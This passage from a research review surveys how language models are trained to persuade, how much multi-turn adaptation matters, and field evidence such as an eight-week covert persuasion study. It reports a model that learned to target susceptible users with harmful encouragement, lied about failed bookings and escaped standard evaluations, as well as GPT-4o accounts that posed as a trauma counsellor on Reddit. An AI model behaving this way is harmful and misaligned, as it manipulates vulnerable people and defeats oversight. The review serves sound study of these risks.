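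The persuader also lists three likely objections to the claim. A separate small network then reads the conversation and estimates how strongly the persuadee holds each one, and the software adds these estimates to the persuader's prompt. The researchers tested several models with and without this information, against the persuadee they had used in training.

| Persuader | Shift without information on objections | Shift with it |
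| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 3B, untrained | 8.44 | 8.18 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, after ToMAP training | 14.47 | 19.19 |
| GPT-4o | 10.17 | 11.69 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.40 | 11.32 |

The information did not help the untrained model, but it increased the trained model's effect on the persuadee by 4.72 points out of 100. A model that had the same kind of training without ever receiving the information shifted the persuadee by about 14.7 points, almost the same as the 14.47 points for the trained model when the information was withheld. The trained model therefore probably didn't do worse without the information just because it had learned to rely on it. Reinforcement learning seems to have taught the model to use estimates that it would otherwise have ignored.

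The difference grew in longer conversations. The model trained without information on objections gained for three turns, then levelled off and declined, partly because it repeated itself. The ToMAP model kept gaining for ten turns and finished 10.64 points ahead of the other trained model, which by then was only about 1.2 points ahead of the untrained model.

However, training against one persuadee can make a model less persuasive with another. The untrained Qwen model shifted Phi-4, a Microsoft model not used in training, by an average of 21.5 points. After reinforcement learning without information on objections, the average shift fell to 16.2 points, while with ToMAP it was 22.0. ToMAP also rewards each message for its immediate effect, so it does little to encourage the model to ask questions.

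### Systems from 2026

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, reward both individual turns and the final outcome. Their simulated persuadees have hidden reasons for resisting, such as a firm belief, a threat to their identity or a dislike of pressure. The persuadees are instructed to permanently reject any strategy that the persuader repeats more than twice without progress.

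After each reply, the software asks the persuadee three questions in a copy of the conversation that the persuader never sees. They are whether the persuader understands its worries, whether the persuader is persuasive, and whether it now feels more open to the proposal. The software reads off the probabilities of "yes" and "no", subtracts one from the other and averages the three results to get a belief score B between −1 and 1. The reward for turn *t* is then

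r_t = (B_t − B_(t−1)) / 2.

At the end of the conversation, the persuader receives 3 points for full acceptance, 1 for conditional acceptance, −1 if the persuadee remains undecided and −3 for a rejection, adjusted for the quality of its strategy. Qwen3 4B trained with the full set of rewards won full acceptance in 52.5 percent of 120 new scenarios, compared with 35.8 percent when trained with only the end-of-conversation rewards. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had no persuasion training, won full acceptance in 25.8 percent.

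A model trained only on rewards for individual turns won full acceptance in 19.2 percent of scenarios, because it made persuadees more receptive without getting them to commit. Doubling the weight on these rewards in the combined version cut its success rate from 52.5 to 30.0 percent.

The trained model asked about the persuadee's concerns in roughly 80 percent of its opening messages, then moved on to concrete plans and requests for a commitment, though it had no instructions to follow this order. Asking helped in the simulator because each kind of resistance called for a different approach. Questions may help less with real people. In MindGames, o3 persuaded people while asking them very little, and this approach failed only with the scripted program.

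Other recent work tries to make simulated persuadees more varied. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) compares persuaders trained only against targets that follow Bayes' rule with persuaders trained against a mixture of targets that update their beliefs in different ways. The researchers tested both on targets whose behaviour they based on estimates from 446 sessions. Training on the mixture raised the average belief change from 0.257 to 0.440 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.204 to 0.344 for Qwen2.5 7B, but slightly lowered it for Mistral 7B, from 0.419 to 0.390. In *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, Zeng and colleagues (2026) propose a persuader that re-estimates the target's personality after every exchange and loses reward if someone who has agreed to donate backs out.

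None of these systems' gains can be converted into points of human attitude change. Some simulated persuadees give in to repetition alone, and the trial with 15 donors suggests that gains can be much smaller with real people. The simulations are better evidence of what a model can learn from training, such as asking questions first or using an estimate of someone's objections, than of how much it would persuade people.

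### Learning whom to manipulate

A model can also learn to treat people differently without anyone intending it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to earn a thumbs-up from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. A minority rated the chatbot well when it encouraged them, and the rest preferred sound advice.

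Even when only 2 percent of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognize them from the character traits they revealed in conversation. It encouraged those users and gave everyone else proper advice. It learned to do this even when nothing in the text described the susceptible users as gullible. The model scored no differently from the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, because the harmful behaviour appeared only with a few users. Filtering bad examples out of the training data helped in some settings. In another setting, the chatbot had been lying about failed bookings, and with filtering it learned to talk users out of booking.

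Training produced this in-context adaptation. Such a skill could easily go unnoticed in an average effect. If training adds 20 points for 2 percent of people and nothing for the rest, the average rises by only 0.4 points, which most experiments would not detect.

The conversations had only one or two turns, so the model relied on cues present from the start and had little chance to test how someone reacted. Attempts to train over as many as ten steps were too unstable to make the behaviour noticeably worse. Researchers have since trained models on longer simulated conversations, including some of up to six turns in work by Liu and colleagues. Liu's group rewarded acceptance and openness instead of user ratings, and did not examine whether the model exploited particular kinds of people. They suggest that also asking whether the persuadee feels pressured could discourage manipulation, but did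 not do this in their experiments.

### Comparing the sizes

The British studies measured both the advantage of conversation and the gains from training on the same scale.

| Change | Effect without it, in points | Gain in points | Relative gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message, GPT-4o | 6.1 | 2.94 | 48% |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message, GPT-4.5 | 6.9 | 3.60 | 52% |
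| Reward model added to open models | 7.3 | 2.32 | 32% |
| Fine-tuning of open models | About 7.3 | 0.26 (not significant) | 4% |
| Reward model added to developers' models | 9.8 | 0.63 | 6% |
| Newer GPT-4o instead of older GPT-4o | 8.6 | 3.50 | 41% |

The 2.94-point gain from conversation and the 2.32-point gain from training come from different models, so they don't show that conversation adds slightly more than training. For the developers' models, which include GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, the gain from conversation is about five times the average gain from the reward model. No one measured the gain from conversation for the open models that benefited most from training.

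The two gains are also measured against different baselines. The gain from conversation is measured against a short text, and it also reflects the additional material, time and effort. The gains from training are measured against conversations in which the model could already read every reply, so they add to whatever ordinary adaptation contributes. A small training gain therefore doesn't show that adaptation matters more.

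The 2.94-point advantage of conversation is an upper limit on the gain from adapting to replies, as long as the other differences did not make conversation less persuasive. Adaptation itself could therefore add much less. The reward model's 2.32-point gain is closer to a lower limit on what training can do, since the model only chose among replies that followed the same instruction. Better training could add much more.

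It is unknown how long the gains from training last. The one-month follow-up covered the first British study, which included no models trained to persuade. By then, the advantage of conversation over a short message had almost disappeared, and the gain from a reward model might fade in the same way.

### A reply now and a rating later

A model adapting within a conversation relies on the person's replies, which are immediate and specific but don't measure attitude. Training relies on the person's final rating, which does measure attitude but comes too late to help persuade that person and doesn't show which of the seven messages had an effect.

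Training on other people's conversations can't show a chatbot when the nurse drives home, but it can reveal effects that she couldn't tell it about. Suppose answering an objection with a number moves people two points further than answering it with a story. If people's changes in attitude have a standard deviation of 20 points, an experiment would need about 1,600 conversations of each kind to detect this difference reliably. A chatbot could not notice it in one chat, but a reward model trained on 56,283 conversations might.

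The reward model also links the two kinds of feedback. It uses attitudes measured in the past to estimate, during a new conversation, how a reply will affect an attitude that hasn't been measured yet. With in-context adaptation alone, a polite "good point" can look like progress, but the reward model can learn to discount the phrase if people who wrote it in earlier conversations usually hadn't changed their attitudes.

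Conversations also supply training data that static messages can't. A leaflet experiment records which text people read and how much their attitudes changed, while a chat experiment can also record people's objections in their own words and the persuader's replies. Operators can collect more of these examples as more people talk to their models, provided they also measure people's attitudes. Outside experiments, operators rarely have those measurements and may have to use substitutes such as a thumbs-up or a donation.

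This makes it hard to attribute the reward model's 2.32-point gain to training or adaptation alone. It counts as a training gain because the reward model had to be trained. But if the gain came from choosing messages that better fitted each person's objections, it would disappear without people's replies.

### An experiment that would separate them

Separating the two would take a factorial experiment, which varies training and access to replies independently. Participants would chat with either a trained or an untrained model. In half of each group, the model would see their replies, and in the other half it would see only their opening statement and its own earlier messages. All four versions would write messages of the same length with about the same number of claims. The results might look like these invented persuasive effects:

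| | Model can't see replies | Model sees replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 7 | 8 |
| Trained | 8.5 | 11 |

Here, seeing replies adds 1 point without training and 2.5 points with it. Training adds 1.5 points when the model can't see replies and 3 points when it can. The interaction is

(11 − 8.5) − (8 − 7) = 1.5 points,

which is the additional benefit that training brings by teaching the model to use replies. An interaction of zero would mean that training had only improved the arguments in general. The total gain of 4 points would consist of 1.5 from training alone, 1 from adaptation alone and 1.5 that requires both.

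Such an experiment would need about 5,600 people in each group, or 22,000 in total, to have an 80 percent probability of detecting an interaction of 1.5 points, if the standard deviation is 20 points. That is feasible, since the second British study had 27,605 participants.

A harder problem is that people notice when a chatbot ignores them. A model trained on ordinary conversations may also do badly when the replies are missing, though researchers could reduce this difficulty by training another version on transcripts without the participants' messages. Best-of-k selection could keep people from feeling ignored, because the speaking model would still see every reply and only the reward model would work from a transcript with the replies removed. If the reward model still added 2.32 points, the gain would come from recognizing generally good arguments. If it added only 1 point, the other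 1.32 would come from judging the chatbot's possible messages in light of what the person had written.

The test of the two reward models has to use new conversations. On old transcripts, the model given people's replies would almost certainly predict final attitudes better, because those replies show how receptive people are. But knowing that someone is stubborn doesn't necessarily help in choosing between 12 candidate responses to them.

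## Repeated and covert conversations in everyday use

A chatbot that the nurse uses every week could learn whether its arguments have a lasting effect on her. If an argument about the congestion charge convinced her on Monday but no longer does on Friday, the chatbot could try another one. Persuaders in one-session experiments never get this evidence. To use it, the chatbot would need a record of earlier conversations, and the nurse would have to keep returning to the subject, which people rarely do in everyday use.

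### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built a chatbot platform and recruited registered voters from three American states to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone with no conditions attached. Another 1,106 used the ordinary version. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary version, but during the final survey they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. Everyone earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

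The chatbot had hidden instructions to add one or two sentences for or against basic income when a conversation already touched on subjects such as jobs, taxes or automation. It could raise the idea at most once per conversation. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it fits naturally into everyday questions about money and work.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.00 to 0.07), or about one point on a scale from 0 to 100. One open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations (0.31 to 0.41), or about 12 points. When the researchers treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote, support rose by 1 percentage point with covert persuasion, which could easily be chance, and by 21 points with the open conversation. Weekly surveys showed no sign of a covert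 effect building up.

People in the covert group held about 65 conversations each, and the chatbot mentioned basic income in 3.4 percent of them, or roughly two per person. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen a mention. The researchers then added an economics story to every user's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60 percent had seen at least one mention.

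The sentences that named basic income came to a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 words in the open one. By a rough calculation, the average person in the covert group read about 120 words on the subject over eight weeks, little more than half of what the open conversation delivered in one sitting. The experiment is good evidence that a chatbot has difficulty finding occasions for covert persuasion, but it provides much less evidence about the effect of weeks of sustained argument.

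### Exposure, covertness and feedback

Low exposure explains part of the tenfold gap between the two approaches. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who heard the intended argument at least once by 51 percentage points. If the instructions affected only those people, the effect on them was about

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations.

That is twice the overall effect but still only a fifth of the effect of an open conversation.

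More frequent mentions did not seem to help. Velez and colleagues used people's earlier chats to predict how many openings each person would give the chatbot. The third of participants with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 in the lowest third, but their attitudes shifted no further. The two groups differed by only about one conversation, so the experiment could easily have missed a benefit from repetition.

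Covertness by itself is a weaker explanation. In an earlier pilot on the same platform, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to present social media as good for mental health. This chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations compared with one that gave a balanced account, so a chatbot with a hidden aim can evidently persuade people when the conversation stays on the subject. The effect fell to 0.10 after three weeks and was indistinguishable from zero after nine. The dialogues about conspiracy theories, by contrast, still had their effect after two months. If the effect of covertly mentioning basic income faded as quickly as the pilot's, a mention in August would have had little influence on the final survey in late September.

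People also changed their minds when they could see that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. They rated the open chatbot 1.55 standard deviations higher on "trying to persuade me" than a control chatbot that discussed autumn. The covert version scored only 0.13 standard deviations higher than the ordinary one, but its users were less willing to recommend the platform or keep using it. The need to avoid suspicion probably limited the covert chatbot's effect by keeping its arguments short and rare.

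It also left the chatbot with little feedback. A user who asks for help with a budget has little reason to object to a passing remark about basic income, and Tomaino found that people argue back less with an AI. If someone did object, the chatbot was instructed to keep the matter brief, and it wasn't instructed to build on what the person had said in earlier weeks. The open conversation differed in all these respects and also came just before the final questions, so the experiment can't show how much the missing feedback mattered. A better test would give two groups the same number of words about basic income over eight weeks, but let the chatbot remember and answer objections in only one group.

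### Four conversations about the same subject

In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) kept people on one subject for longer: 770 Italian adults each had four weekly conversations about climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation. Each person always talked to the same model, one of four including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Participants began by writing at least 50 words about their view and sent ten messages per session, which gave the model 40 messages to learn from over the four weeks.

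After each session, participants rated how convinced they were of their initial position and how much the conversation had changed their views. People who started out highly convinced rarely became much less convinced. Reports of changed views varied more, and people who trusted language models reported more change, which is the main basis for the claim in the paper's title. But people who trust language models may simply be more willing to say that one influenced them. Graham and Coppock's work on survey questions also gives reason for caution about any self-reported change in views.

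The stable ratings are also hard to interpret. People gave their first rating after the first conversation, so the ratings would look just as stable if that conversation changed someone's mind and the next three had no further effect. Carrillo and colleagues describe no comparison group without conversations, and they do not report whether the models could see transcripts from earlier weeks. If the models could not, the study tested four separate short conversations, and no model could have drawn on 40 messages. In the first three rounds of each session, the software also offered people ready-made replies that challenged the model, which may have made them more resistant.

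### The cost of getting a reply

Both studies paid people to keep talking. A campaign has to find people who will talk to its chatbot, and Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated what that costs. They first compared chatbots with videos in two survey experiments. A chatbot running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a three-minute video of a teacher had almost the same effect on attitudes to university fees for illegal immigrants, both immediately and five weeks later. In the second experiment, campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds did at least as well as a chatbot running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. (The newer models that Chen, Kalla and Le tested in 2026 did better than a campaign video.)

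The team then tried to recruit people through ads on Meta's platforms, with and without a $1 reward for chatting, and calculated the cost of using Prolific. The cost per persuaded voter is the cost of reaching one person divided by the expected change in their support.

| Method | Cost per conversation or view | Assumed effect, in percentage points | Cost per persuaded voter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
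| Chatbot, through an advertisement | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, through an advertisement with a $1 reward | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |
| Video advertisement on YouTube | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |

The chatbot looks cheaper than the video only because the calculation assumes that the chatbot keeps its full experimental effect in the real world, while the video keeps 1 percent. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect would carry over, and used the lowest answer. With the median answer, 14 percent, the video would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. It would be cheaper than all three chatbot methods if it kept just over 2 percent of its effect. The researchers acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, since people on Prolific engaged with it more than people on Meta did.

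The recruitment figures are more informative than the costs. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement with the $1 reward, 102 wrote to the chatbot at least once and 73 at least twice. Fewer than 1 percent therefore wrote a second message that the chatbot could respond to. Suppose that responding to later replies adds 3 points to a conversation, roughly the upper limit for GPT-4o in the British studies. Averaged over everyone who saw the advertisement, the gain is

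0.0088 × 3 ≈ 0.03 points.

A tiny improvement to the advertisement, which all 8,253 people saw, would achieve as much. How well the chatbot uses replies makes no difference for the other 99 percent.

Campaigns that text voters also get few replies. Before a Wisconsin court election, an AI assistant sent messages to more than 1.1 million voters, and just over 10,000 responded, according to Wisconsin Public Radio. A partner at a company that sells such services gave a much higher response rate, 5 to 10 percent, in WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*. Replies can help a campaign even if they don't help it persuade the person who wrote them. The chatbots described in CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* also record what voters care about, and a campaign could use those records to write better leaflets for everyone else.

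People also raise politics with chatbots unprompted, though not often. Bode and Groome (2026) report in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* that between 5 and 18 percent of queries in two collections of conversations were political, and most asked for facts. Only 8 percent of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. Simon (2026) concludes in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that the hard part is getting people's attention.

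### The dispute over missing effects

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI's influence isn't visible in the world, though it should be if AI is as persuasive as experiments suggest. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterm elections. About 90 percent of the money came from Republicans, who lost heavily and did worse than their polling in key races. In one campaign, 1.7 percent of targeted voters responded to AI text messages. In OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used its models, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread.

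Tadepalli's explanation is that experiments make persuasion easy because participants have agreed to pay attention and tend to trust the chatbot. This applies even to the donation experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, because its participants had also signed up.

However, the election results are weak evidence about conversation. AI-generated advertisements are static messages, and campaigns are still learning how to use them, as Republican strategists said in Javaid (2026), *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. Text conversations reached too few people to visibly change a national result. If the Wisconsin chatbot had won over 5 percent of the 10,000 people who responded, it would have gained 500 votes, about 0.05 percent of the voters it texted. Polls are often wrong by several points, so they could not detect a gain that small.

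The opposing view is that covert or scattered influence is hard to observe. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also thinks that AI has had less real-world influence than experiments suggest, but stresses how uncertain this is and gives a counterexample. Researchers in Zurich secretly had GPT-4o post on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. Its accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of users for changing people's minds, and some lied about who they were, for instance by posing as a trauma counsellor. People on that forum want replies and answer them, so the model had a willing audience, which campaign chatbots lack.

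The experiment on basic income supports both views. It took a control group and 2,566 survey responses to detect a shift of about one point in 100, which nobody could have noticed by watching public opinion. Velez and colleagues point out that even a small effect could matter in a close election. But they tested a hidden campaign directly, on a topic chosen to make persuasion easy, and found little effect. Anyone who suspects much larger hidden effects would have to assume a different method, such as a model trained to persuade or a chatbot that relies on biased sources.

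| Evidence | What it can detect | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Survey experiments | How far a conversation moves people who take part | Whether people would start or continue it without being paid |
| Randomized field experiments | The average effect in everyday use, including rare exposure | Very small effects and methods that nobody tested |
| Response rates and costs | How many people talk to a chatbot, and at what price | Whether they change their minds |
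| Election results and polls | Large shifts across the electorate | Small or local shifts, and what caused them |
| Reports on influence operations | Campaigns that investigators discover | Campaigns that stay hidden |
| Audits of chatbots' answers | Political slant in replies to standard questions | Persuasion aimed only at certain users |

Velez and colleagues recommend independent audits that put the same questions to chatbots over time and look for changes in the answers. In-context adaptation makes such audits harder, because a model may behave harmfully with only a few users, as one trained by Williams, Carroll and colleagues did. Auditors would have to pose as many different people and carry on each conversation for several turns to find this kind of covert persuasion.
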